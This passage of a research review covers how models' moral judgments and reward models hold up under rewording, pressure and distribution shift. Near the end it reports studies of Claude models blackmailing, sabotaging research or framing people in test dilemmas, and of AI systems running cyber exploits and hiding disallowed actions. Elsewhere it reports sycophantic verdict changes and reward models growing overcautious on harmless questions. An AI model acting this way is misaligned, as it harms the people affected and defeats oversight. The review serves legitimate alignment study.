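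Scoring by groups can also reverse a comparison between models. If a model gets each item right with probability p and its errors are independent, it gets a whole justice group of four right with probability p⁴. ALBERT's justice scores of 59.9% and 38.2% would then correspond to single-item accuracies of 88.0% and 78.6%, a loss of 9.4 points. BERT-base's scores of 26.0% and 7.6% would correspond to 71.4% and 52.5%, a loss of 18.9 points. ALBERT lost more than BERT-base in group score (21.7 points against 18.4) but about half as much in estimated single-item accuracy.

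None of these figures is effective robustness, which requires a baseline line. Six models with such different training are too few to fit one.

### What the filter selected

The Hard Test cases come from the same writers and the same forum as the training data, so they are ID by the source-based definition and differ only in how they were selected. Hendrycks and colleagues trained distil-BERT and distil-RoBERTa on four-fifths of the examples and measured their loss on the rest. They did this five times, holding out a different fifth each time, so that every example had a loss from both models. The examples with the highest average loss became the Hard Test, and the normal Test is a sample of the remaining examples.

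This filtering widens the gap between the two test scores by removing the hardest cases from the normal Test and putting only those cases in the Hard Test. Models can also score below chance as a result. On the hard utilitarian comparisons, where chance is 50%, BERT-base scored 44.9% and the word-averaging model 42.6%. These models had probably learned cues that work on most of the data, and the filter kept the cases where those cues give the wrong answer.

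BERT-base may have done so badly partly because distil-BERT, one of the filter models, is a compressed copy of it. GPT-3 was not closely related to any filter model and had not trained on the ETHICS examples, so it had less opportunity to learn the same misleading cues. Similarity to a filter model can't be the whole explanation, because ALBERT lost about as many points as RoBERTa-large, and only RoBERTa-large was closely related to one. Training on the same examples as the filter models may matter more. Either way, GPT-3's small gap is poor evidence that prompting makes a model robust.

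A high loss can also mean that the label is wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a further round of label checks for the normal Test, and they had English speakers in India relabel its short commonsense cases. The majority answer matched the official label 93.9% of the time, and they suspect that idioms and misunderstandings caused many of the mismatches. They give no such figure for the Hard Test, so it is unknown whether people agree with its labels as often.

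### Framing errors and contested cases

Some of the models' errors came from small changes in wording. In one test sentence, the narrator advised a woman to have her ovaries sterilised "to improve the gene pool". BERT-base gave a 37% probability that this was clearly wrong, and 63% when the narrator "commanded" her instead. Some increase is defensible, since a command is worse than advice. But in another version of the sentence, changing the woman's name from Lauren to Ruth lowered the probability from 55% to 46%, even though the name is morally irrelevant.

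For utilitarianism, the models learned to give each situation s a number U(s) for its pleasantness. Training reduced the loss

-log σ(U(s₁) - U(s₂)),

where s₁ is the situation people preferred and σ converts any number into a probability. RoBERTa-large did well enough at ranking pairs, with 79.5% correct on the normal Test, but the numbers behind the rankings were often absurd. It rated a half-full cup at 0.2 and a half-empty one at -1.7. Winning $100,000 scored 15.2 and winning $101,101 scored 11.5. The death of everyone on Earth came out as better than a severe car accident.

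A model that is unreliable on contested cases would be safer to use if it could recognise them. Hendrycks and colleagues collected about 1,000 forum stories on which voters had split roughly evenly, then checked whether models were less certain about these than about clear-cut ones. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen contested case gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen clear one, so 50% is chance. RoBERTa-large reached 69%, BERT-large 58% and ALBERT 56%. Better moral accuracy did not bring better detection of contested cases, since ALBERT had the best average accuracy and the worst detection.

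### Scores of later models

Scores have risen a great deal since 2020. Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel (2023), in *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset*, tested GPT-4 on 50 or 100 Hard Test examples from each part of the dataset. Several of their tasks were easier than the originals.

| Part | ALBERT-xxlarge | GPT-4 | What differed for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | 38.2 | 86 | The prompt included 50 similar labelled examples |
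| Deontology | 37.2 | 76 | No training on the task |
| Virtue ethics | 37.8 | 88 | It picked one trait out of five, so chance was 20% |
| Utilitarianism | 67.4 | 88 | It compared the two situations directly |
| Commonsense morality | 59.0 | 86 | The score uses the better question for each length of story |

GPT-4 scored 70% on justice without examples, 77% with 50 random examples, and 86% with 50 examples chosen for their similarity to the question. Some of the gain may therefore have come from learning the annotators' standard.

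The wording of the question mattered about as much. On short commonsense stories, GPT-4 was 95% accurate when the prompt asked whether the narrator's actions were acceptable and 78% accurate when it asked whether the narrator did the right thing. On long stories, it was 60% accurate when asked whether the narrator was an "asshole", the forum's term, and 78% accurate when asked about right and wrong. The samples were small, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a difference of 17 or 18 points could easily change a comparison between two models.

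Rodionov and colleagues also dispute some of the labels. In one example, the speaker claims to deserve a new hotel room because the first one had a bug in it. GPT-4 called this unreasonable and was marked wrong, but the right answer depends on whether the bug was a housefly or a bed bug.

By 2025, the brief commonsense cases left little room for improvement. With the best prompts in *ProMoral-Bench* (2026), GPT-4.1 was 96% accurate, Claude Sonnet 4 94%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 93% and DeepSeek-V3.1 92%. Scores are still lower when a model must answer a whole group of questions correctly to get credit. On *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese counterpart of ETHICS, GPT-4o scored above 90% on commonsense morality and utilitarianism but 44.5% on virtue ethics, where it had to get all five traits in a group right. If its errors were independent, that would correspond to about 85% accuracy on individual traits.

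These newer tests also support the claim that larger models are more accurate. In *JETHICS*, the 13-billion-parameter version of the Japanese model llm-jp outscored the 3.7-billion-parameter version on all seven measures, with the largest gap, 36 points, on the duties that come with a role. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) reports that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model scored 52% on utilitarianism and the 70-billion-parameter one scored 76%. Further training without human labels raised these scores to 60% and 82%. The same training raised the smaller model's score on commonsense morality from 65% to 86%, so a base model's score before such training can greatly understate what it learned in pretraining.

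Such gains may reflect general capability rather than specifically moral skill. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely track general capability and training compute. Some evidence also suggests that moral skills transfer poorly between the parts of ETHICS. In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan studied six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters using probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. Probes trained on deontology partly worked on virtue ethics, but those trained on commonsense morality failed badly on justice. The probes also relied partly on the fixed sentence patterns of each part, so poor transfer may come from the probes rather than the models.

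A change of language is closer to the natural shifts in earlier sections. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models with 2 to 70 billion parameters on several datasets. In English, the models' F1 on ETHICS ranged from 0.77 on justice and deontology to 0.93 on commonsense morality. On UniMoral, a set of dilemmas labelled separately by speakers of six languages, F1 was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Neither bad translation nor a bias toward English speakers' labels can explain these differences. But speakers of some languages may have agreed less with one another, which would lower the best possible score.

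### Retelling the same dispute

Researchers can also check whether a model's verdict stays the same when a dispute is rewritten without changing the morally relevant facts, which doesn't require deciding who is right. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* used 2,939 disputes posted to the forum AmItheAsshole in early 2025, recent enough that the models were less likely to have trained on them. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each dispute in 11 ways. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B then judged who was at fault, giving 129,156 judgments of the rewritten disputes. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and found the core conflict unchanged in all of them.

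| Change to the dispute | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (three repeated runs did not all agree) | 8.3% |
| Surface edit, such as a remark about the weather | 7.5% |
| Persuasive cue, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.8% |
| First-person retelling without the forum's language | 21.3% |
| Third-person retelling | 27.3% |

Surface edits changed no more verdicts than repeating the question did. Retelling the dispute from a different point of view changed far more, and 37.9% of the disputes kept their verdict through the surface edits but flipped when the point of view changed. Across all the rewrites, most flips changed whether the narrator was to blame. Verdicts that blamed nobody flipped several times as often as those that blamed the other person.

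Only some of this is error. The researchers acknowledge that a new point of view can subtly change how intentional an act seems or how close the people are. Removing the forum's language may also change the labelling standard, because being "at fault" is slightly different from being an "asshole". GPT-4's scores on the long ETHICS stories showed a similar effect.

Changing how the models were asked for a verdict had effects of a similar size. On a sample of 1,200 original and rewritten disputes, the structured ways of asking gave the same verdict only 67.6% of the time (kappa 0.55). For the original texts alone, requesting an explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions into the system prompt changed 22.5%. When the models received only the story, with no request for a verdict, 55% of verdicts changed, and the share blaming only the narrator fell from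 38.2% to 9.2%, partly because many replies offered advice without blaming anyone.

These rates are not directly comparable with those for rewording. The smaller sample had equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, while more than half of the verdicts in the full set blamed the other person, the kind that changed least often. The smaller sample would therefore have shown more changes than the full set under any test.

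Four models that reason at length before answering were no steadier, changing 19.4% of their verdicts on the same sample. Their written reasoning did help identify difficult cases. When the models rechecked their conclusions on a dispute extensively, they agreed with one another only 24.6% of the time, compared with 81.7% when they did little rechecking. For the four original models, disagreement between repeated runs also predicted which verdicts would flip. Both signals look more useful than the 2020 uncertainty scores, although they predict disagreement between models or runs, not among people.

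### Paraphrases and rising stakes

A robust model should ignore changes in a case's wording but respond to changes in its stakes. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) tested nine recent models for this in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, with the models acting as agents. In one of three scenarios, a support agent decides whether to recommend a costlier smart-home plan to a confused elderly customer. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of the scenario and raised the price in five steps, from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension. They ran each model 100 times on every combination of paraphrase and price.

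Paraphrasing alone could greatly change how often a model acted. For each model, Libert and colleagues report the largest difference between paraphrases in any of 15 combinations of scenario and stakes. It ranged from 46 percentage points for Mistral Large to 99 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which almost always acted under one wording and almost never under another. Because these are maximums, the typical difference is smaller.

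The models responded more sensibly to the stakes. Let p̄ⱼ be the share of runs in which a model acts at level j, averaged over the paraphrases. Apart from a correction for sampling noise, the measure of consistent movement is

M = |p̄₅ - p̄₁| / Σ|p̄ⱼ₊₁ - p̄ⱼ|.

The score equals 1 if the model's recommendations shift in only one direction as the stakes rise, and it falls if they shift back. Only five of the 27 combinations of model and scenario scored below 0.9. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the costlier plan in 96% of runs at the lowest price and 2% at the highest. This is a large but reasonable change, which a test that counted every change as a failure would have penalised.

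Models were also often undecided. Decisiveness, defined as 1 minus four times the average of p̄ⱼ(1 - p̄ⱼ), is zero when a model acts in half of its runs at every level. Six of the nine models had a decisiveness below 0.2 in a scenario about disclosing a financial company's data policies. Good results in one scenario did not carry over to another. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.99 for handling a chemical leak and 0.21 for the data policies.

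Libert and colleagues conclude that no tested model has a coherent policy that developers could align with anyone's values. Three scenarios are a narrow basis for that conclusion, as the researchers partly acknowledge. They also warn that training models to score well on these measures could make the models follow rules rigidly.

### People's judgments shift too

People are also sensitive to framing, so perfect stability may be the wrong standard. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, compared people and models directly. They started with dilemmas in which one option, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages, breaks a moral rule. They then stated the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with the decision-maker's family. Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule,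 usually by 5 to 15 percentage points.

In a survey covering 20 of the dilemmas, 132 people also became more likely to choose to break the rule. The table shows the average increase in percentage points.

| Respondents | Benefits stated | Suffering described | Family involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models under 10 billion parameters | 10.8 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| Models with 10 to 100 billion | 12.1 | 9.2 | 8.3 |
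| Models over 100 billion | 11.7 | 9.2 | 10.7 |
| People | 8.3 | 10.5 | 12.2 |

Larger models changed their answers more, and the size of their shifts was closer to people's when suffering or family was involved. They would still look less robust on a test that rewarded only consistent answers. They were also more decisive on the original dilemmas. The smallest models were within 10 points of an even split on 17% of dilemmas, compared with 6.5% for the largest.

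The comparison of sizes is rough because only four of the models with known sizes have more than 10 billion parameters, and they come from three developers. The people in the survey were mostly young and European, and they judged fewer dilemmas than the models did. Averages can also be similar even when individual cases differ. GPT-4o mini agreed with people on 65% of the original dilemmas, more than any other model, but the correlation between its shifts and people's shifts was only 0.28 to 0.50.

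Resembling people is not obviously the right goal either. A personal assistant might reasonably give extra weight to its user's family, but a system that advises a court should not. Sauter and Schirmer leave open how sensitive to context a model should be, but they show that the sensitivity can be adjusted. Adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in the internal activity of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model strengthened or removed the effect of context, and lowered scores on tests of general ability and ethics by 1 to 3 points.

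### Pressure from the user

A user who only insists that the model is wrong gives it no new moral reason to change its verdict. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?*, tested 23 vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on photographs paired with moral questions. A simulated user disagreed with the model's answer for up to five turns. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed, as a simple average over three types of moral question.

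| Model series | Parameters, in billions | Verdicts changed, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3, 7, 32 | 72%, 78%, 88% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2, 4, 8, 30 | 81%, 60%, 56%, 71% |
| Gemma 3 | 4, 12, 27 | 78%, 72%, 90% |
| InternVL3 | 2, 8, 14, 38 | 51%, 27%, 25%, 14% |
| InternVL3.5 | 4, 8, 14, 38 | 69%, 35%, 31%, 17% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 7, 13 | 91%, 72% |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 7, 13, 34 | 97%, 66%, 17% |

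Liu and colleagues suggest that greater capacity can make models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with the user. Their results for Qwen2.5-VL fit this, as do those for Gemma, whose largest model yielded more than the smaller ones. But in both InternVL series and both LLaVA series, larger models yielded less, often by a wide margin. Model family made a bigger difference than size. InternVL3 with 38 billion parameters changed 14% of its verdicts, while Qwen2.5-VL with 32 billion changed 88%. This suggests that the models' training matters more than their number of parameters.

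Model size mattered less when the prompt contained an invented cultural, historical or legal excuse for the act. These excuses changed a little over 40% of verdicts on average. Across the different kinds of pressure, telling a model to follow its safety policies restored 22% of the changed verdicts, and asking it to review its own answer restored 38%. The main measure counts every change of verdict as a failure, so a model that never changed its verdict would score perfectly even if that verdict was wrong.

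## Preference models on unfamiliar prompts and responses

A preference model, or reward model, scores an assistant's responses by predicting how much people would like them. Developers train assistants to earn high scores, so an assistant can learn bad habits from the preference model's mistakes. Preference models are less accurate on unfamiliar text, and unfamiliar responses seem to reduce their accuracy more than unfamiliar prompts do. Larger models are clearly better at recognising correct answers, but size helps less with matters of taste, and larger models did worse on one test of harm.

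### Learning from comparisons

The training data are comparisons. Each has a prompt x and two responses, one of which a person preferred. Developers usually start from a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, r(x, y), for a response y. Training reduces the same kind of loss as the pleasantness rankings in ETHICS,

-log σ(r_chosen - r_rejected),

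where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(-z)) turns the difference in scores into the model's probability that people prefer the chosen response.

If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response is 2 points ahead, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it is 2 points behind, the loss is 2.13. The probability and loss depend only on the difference between the two scores, so a single score has no meaning by itself.

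A preference model is exposed to two kinds of distribution shift. Like any model, it receives new prompts from users. The responses it scores also change, because an assistant trained to score well produces responses increasingly unlike the ones that people compared in the preference data.

### Unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested the two shifts separately. They used one English preference model to pick the better of two summaries, then translated the source text, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. The calibration error in the table is the average difference between the model's confidence and its accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence.

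| Source text | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Guessing would score 50%, so translating the summaries removed about 30% of the model's above-chance accuracy, and translating the source text removed about 9%. The translation itself may explain some of this loss, because people had compared the English summaries, and a translation program can remove the difference between a clumsy summary and a good one.

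LeVine and colleagues also garbled the text by inserting, deleting and replacing random words. Accuracy fell less than they expected, even with completely random prompts. A model that can choose between summaries without a readable source must rely largely on features of the summaries themselves, such as fluency. This kind of robustness to new prompts is unhelpful, because the model might give a high score to a well-written summary of the wrong article.

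When the responses were lightly garbled, accuracy fell faster than confidence. With heavy garbling, confidence also fell and calibration became excellent. Results for the translated summaries resembled those for lightly garbled responses, so the model was most overconfident on text that was somewhat unfamiliar.

Some developers skip the separate preference model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant itself on the comparisons, and the trained assistant π then implies a score for any response:

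r(x, y) = β · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

Here π_ref is the model before this training and β is a constant. A response scores well if training made it more probable. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared these implied scores with explicit preference models, using three base models with 2 or 7 billion parameters. They trained on one collection of comparisons and tested on five others. The explicit model won about half of the contests (52%) on ID data and more than 90% on OOD data, where the implied scores were 3% less accurate on average and 7% less accurate at worst.

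Because the two kinds of model were about equally accurate on ID data, the OOD difference is close to a difference in effective robustness. The difference also fits poorly with the feature-distortion theory of Kumar and colleagues, since the explicit model is the one that gets a new output layer. Lin and colleagues mention one conjecture, that learning to generate good responses is harder than learning to tell good responses from bad ones. They found the same ordering when they changed only the prompts, from Reddit posts to news articles, and when they changed only the responses. They did not isolate the effect of model size.

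### Rewording

Rewording can also change which response a preference model scores higher, even when the quality stays the same. *reWordBench* (2025) applies 28 changes to comparisons from RewardBench, an existing test. In one, as *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes it, a separate model paraphrases the prompt and responses. Another converts the text to speech and back. Accuracy fell substantially, often to below chance under the more adversarial changes. Smaller and larger models had similar drops, which is evidence against the claim that size narrows the gap. Some of the changes may alter the meaning slightly, so part of the drop could be legitimate.

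*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests models that score recorded behaviour against a written instruction. How consistent the scores were depended on how the instruction was reworded. On one measure of inconsistency, GPT-5.1 scored 0.15 when synonyms replaced some of the words and 0.30 when the instruction switched between describing an action and describing its goal. Similarly, moral verdicts changed little after surface edits and much more after a retelling from another point of view. Two small models trained specifically to score behaviour were more consistent than the general-purpose ones, so scale alone was not enough. More accurate models were not reliably more consistent.

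### Rules that the comparisons don't settle

Several rules may fit a set of comparisons equally well, so good results on similar data don't show which rule a model learned. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 distribution shifts to study this problem and ran most of their experiments on a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters. The model had to pick the response that better followed an instruction. In the "extreme" shifts, the training and test tasks look very different. Each "probing" shift checks for a particular misunderstanding.

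To account for tasks a model can't do, they divided its accuracy on the new task after training on the old one by the accuracy it could reach when trained on the new one. They call this ratio elicitation. It was often high on the extreme shifts. For example, after training on Python problems, the model scored 84% on questions about American history, which was 87% of the accuracy it could reach by training on such questions.

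The models did much worse on the probing shifts. Models trained on ordinary instructions preferred plainly disobedient responses when the prompt offered the responder $100 to disobey. They also preferred accurate answers when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones. In the training data, the response that followed the instruction was usually also the one that sounded like a helpful person on the internet, so a model could have reached a low loss by learning to prefer either quality.

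A simple baseline supports this reading. It picks whichever response is more predictable to the pretrained model, with no training on comparisons. The trained model agreed with this baseline on 70% of the test examples and was right on only 66%. But the baseline's accuracy on the training tasks only weakly predicted how much its errors later overlapped with the trained model's, so the trained model had probably not learned to prefer predictable text as a shortcut. Clymer and colleagues suggest instead that features common in pretraining data are easier to learn during training.

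Between 3 and 30 billion parameters, accuracy rose with model size on the extreme shifts but did not improve on average on the probing shifts. The larger models' errors also overlapped more with the baseline's. Size apparently helped models handle new tasks but did not help them adopt the intended rule. Across all 69 shifts, the accuracies of the 7- and 30-billion-parameter models had a correlation of 0.90, so the two models usually did poorly on the same shifts.

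The published benchmark keeps 15 of the hardest shifts. On these, a method that reads a preference direction from the model's internal activity beat standard fine-tuning, although fine-tuning had the higher in-distribution accuracy, 94% against 86%. On average, the method gained 12% of attainable accuracy over the baseline, while fine-tuning gained 4%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Clymer and colleagues chose shifts on which standard fine-tuning did badly. Across all the extreme shifts, the two methods tied. Even the method that did better on the benchmark was near or below chance on 6 of its 15 shifts.

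### Fifteen million comparisons

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, is the largest test of scale. The team trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. In each pair, the answer with more net upvotes counted as preferred. The twelve main test sets all came from other sources, so every result is OOD.

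They chose StackExchange after training separate versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites. On RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, the StackExchange version scored 76.7%, the Quora version 66.1% and the Reddit version 59.5%. A version trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board scored 75.0%, which suggests that the site supplying the answers and votes mattered much more than the topic of the prompts. This agrees with LeVine and colleagues' finding that new prompts do less harm than new responses. The main experiment reused benchmarks that had guided the choice of site, so its results may look slightly better than they would on fresh tests.

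The next table shows how the loss on the test sets changed as the models saw more comparisons.

| Test sets | What the model must do | Effect of more comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (3) | Reject responses with planted errors, and polished ones that miss the question | Loss fell steadily at every size |
| Objective (6) | Recognise correct mathematics, code, factual answers and compliance with instructions | No improvement at 1.5 billion parameters; at 7 billion, weak gains on two sets and rising loss on harder ones; steady gains on all six at 72 billion |
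| Subjective (3) | Match the choices of Chatbot Arena users, trained annotators or GPT-4 | No steady improvement at any size |

The adversarial gains seem to come from the models unlearning a tendency to favour longer answers. Early in training, they got 82% of pairs right when voters had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% when voters had preferred the shorter one. With more training, accuracy stayed about the same on the first group and kept rising on the second. StackExchange contains many short answers that beat long ones, which penalise a model that relies on length. This may be why more data helped here, while more parameters did not help on the probing shifts of GENIES, where the training data contained few examples that would penalise the wrong rule.

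On the objective tests, whether the extra data helped depended on model size. This is stronger evidence for the benefit of size than most of the results from fine-tuned classifiers, but it supports only the claim that larger models have higher OOD accuracy. It does not show that their OOD accuracy is higher than their ID accuracy would predict, because Wang and colleagues did not fit a line between ID and OOD scores. A large model that knows more mathematics should judge mathematical answers better both ID and OOD.

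### Why subjective scores stayed flat

Wang and colleagues attribute the flat subjective results partly to style. People and AI judges often favour long, heavily formatted responses. As the forum-trained models grew and saw more data, they relied less on length and formatting, so they lost credit with judges who still cared about them. To test this, Wang and colleagues combined the model's score difference D with the difference in style Z, which covers length, lists, headings and bold text:

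R = α · D + β · Z.

They fitted α and β to the test labels, which in effect adjusts every model to the judges' style preferences without the model having to learn them. With this correction, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion-parameter one, except on GPT-4's choices, where it was still slightly behind. Style had therefore hidden a benefit of size, but not of data, since the corrected losses still didn't improve with more comparisons. The correction changed almost nothing for the trained annotators.

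Disagreement among people could also flatten the curve. Suppose people split 60 to 40 on a pair of responses. The best possible score difference is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, which gives an average loss of 0.673. Giving both responses the same score gives 0.693, so even a perfect model does only slightly better. A model that favours the majority's choice by 2 points makes the same choice as the perfect model but has a loss of 0.93. Loss can therefore rise while accuracy stays the same, because a model grows more confident. Overconfidence can't fully explain the flat losses, though, since they remained flat after fitting α, which rescales the score differences.

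Disagreement between raters probably matters most for Chatbot Arena, whose users vote without guidelines. The preference models that Wang and colleagues tested matched those votes between 55% and 69% of the time. We can't tell how close 69% is to the highest achievable accuracy without knowing how often two users agree. Disagreement is a weaker explanation for the models' mismatches with trained annotators, who followed written guidelines and whose labels were checked for consensus.

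A remaining possibility is that StackExchange voters and the judges apply different labelling standards. Wang and colleagues had the preference models choose among 256 candidate answers, and an AI judge rated the choices on two benchmarks. On Arena Hard, where the judge is instructed to value concise answers, scores kept improving until about 10 million comparisons. On Alpaca Eval, where the judge is asked only for the best answer from a human point of view, the 72-billion-parameter model's score peaked at 0.6 million. The two benchmarks also differ in their prompts, but different labelling standards would produce this contrast.

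Changing the training comparisons also helped. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 800,000 comparisons from preference datasets built for assistants matched Chatbot Arena votes about 66% of the time, against 63% for one trained on the same number of StackExchange pairs. The assistant comparisons probably resemble the test in both the style of the responses and the standard for judging them, so the gain may not all come from the standard. Still, a difference in standard is the best available explanation for the flat results with trained annotators, where style and disagreement explain the least.

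Models' predictions of what people like don't seem to converge as the models get larger. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026) prompted models to estimate how likely various travellers were to choose each of 300 airports. Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters rarely agreed on the five most likely destinations, and changing the model's size affected the answers more than changing the prompt did. The study measured how much the models agreed with each other, not how accurately they predicted real travellers' choices.

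### What size adds after fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the forum-trained models on three smaller sets of human and AI preferences. The table shows the models' accuracies, corrected for style and averaged over those three sets.

| Test | 7 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 67.8% | 76.4% | +8.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 56.6% | 61.5% | +4.9 |
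| Polished but wrong answers (OffsetBias) | 85.1% | 88.4% | +3.3 |
| Planted factual errors (RM-Bench) | 81.9% | 82.0% | +0.1 |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 65.2% | 67.5% | +2.3 |
| GPT-4's judgments of helpfulness | 78.4% | 80.4% | +2.0 |
| Safety (RewardBench) | 92.0% | 93.0% | +1.0 |
| Harmlessness (RMB) | 69.6% | 66.2% | -3.3 |

A tenfold increase in model size raised accuracy after fine-tuning by about 2 points on subjective preferences, so "no scaling trend" is too strong a description. The gains on exam questions and science were much larger.

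The fall on harmlessness is the most worrying result for using models to judge values. The smaller model scored higher with all three fine-tuning sets, and in all three comparisons between models that had skipped the forum training. During the forum training, the loss on this test fell for the smallest model, levelled off for the middle one and rose for the largest. Wang and colleagues traced the rise to harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as one about weapons in a game. The models still identified harmful requests but became too cautious about these harmless ones. As with GPT-3.5-turbo on online comments, this looks more like a shift in the threshold for harm than a loss of skill.

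Fine-tuning could also undo gains from the forum data. The forum-trained models recognised planted factual errors about 90% of the time, but the largest scored 79% after fine-tuning on the UltraFeedback dataset.

### How far value training carries over

The same question about transfer applies to the assistants that preference models help to train. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied it in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas in which the company's Claude models could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. In an early attempt, training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%.

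Selecting the training examples with Anthropic's preference model worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues believe that the model's scores were a poor measure of proper conduct in such scenarios. Most of Claude's safety training at the time had consisted of ordinary conversations, while the scenarios had Claude acting on its own with software tools. Both the prompts and the responses probably differed from those in the preference model's training data.

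When the training responses explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell sharply, to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. Kutasov and colleagues then matched that result with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. In the smaller dataset, which looked quite unlike the test, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice.

The advice data also led to the best overall score on a broader automated audit of behaviour. The audit is better evidence of transfer than the dilemmas, because the researchers used dilemma scores to develop their datasets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the risk of training on scenarios like those in the test. It was trained on such scenarios and had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than later models trained without them.

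The format of the advice data was not enough on its own to produce the benefit. In a final step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the principles Claude should follow. Without that step, the rate was 19%. In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though they did not describe the test scenarios. Much of this advantage remained after later reinforcement learning. Varied training data also helped, as it did in pretraining. Adding descriptions of software tools to ordinary safety conversations sped up improvement on the dilemmas, even though the tools were of no use in those conversations.

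Success on these tests does not mean the problem is solved. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and have tried to cover up disallowed actions. Other evidence is more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

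The last result shows that a training method can work at more than one size, but not that larger models generalize further from their training to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence on how their methods scale.

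## Whether the trends extend to judgments about unprecedented outcomes

Nobody can directly measure how accurately a model judges outcomes that nobody has lived through, such as a society in which people can copy their minds. Any estimate has to extrapolate from trends on tests with known answers. The case for extrapolating is reasonable for average accuracy by present human standards, but much weaker for judging what people would approve of after long reflection, or for a model whose scores guide a search through many options.

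### The argument for extension

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Models learn value concepts, such as cruelty, fairness and consent, from the same diverse text as other concepts.
2. Models that do better on familiar cases usually do better on new cases too.
3. Better models should therefore judge unfamiliar outcomes better.

Good evidence supports the first premise, since base models answer many moral questions correctly before anyone trains them on moral labels. It remains uncertain whether existing text contains the concepts that a new situation will require.

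The second premise generalises from pairs of datasets that researchers could label. Each pair has its own line, and some pairs have no line or one that slopes down. A new kind of outcome would form a new pair, whose line may not resemble the old ones. The premise also has less support on questions of value, since larger preference models gained little on subjective comparisons.

The conclusion also combines two abilities, because a model judging an untried policy has to forecast the policy's effects and then evaluate them. Better general knowledge should clearly improve the forecast, but it may improve the evaluation less.

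### The dispute over GPT-4

In the forum post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 had made value specification, one part of AI alignment, look easier than some researchers had expected. Value specification means producing an explicit function that rates outcomes about as reliably as an ordinary person would. Barnett thought GPT-4 was close to being such a function because anyone can ask it whether an outcome is good and read the answer. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about good outcomes, or that alignment as a whole is easy.

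The post addressed three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, replied that an AI's knowledge of human values had never been in dispute. He had always expected a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of, and thought the hard part was making an AI want those things. Barnett answered that he had explicitly granted this in the post, and that his claim was about having a function people could inspect and use.

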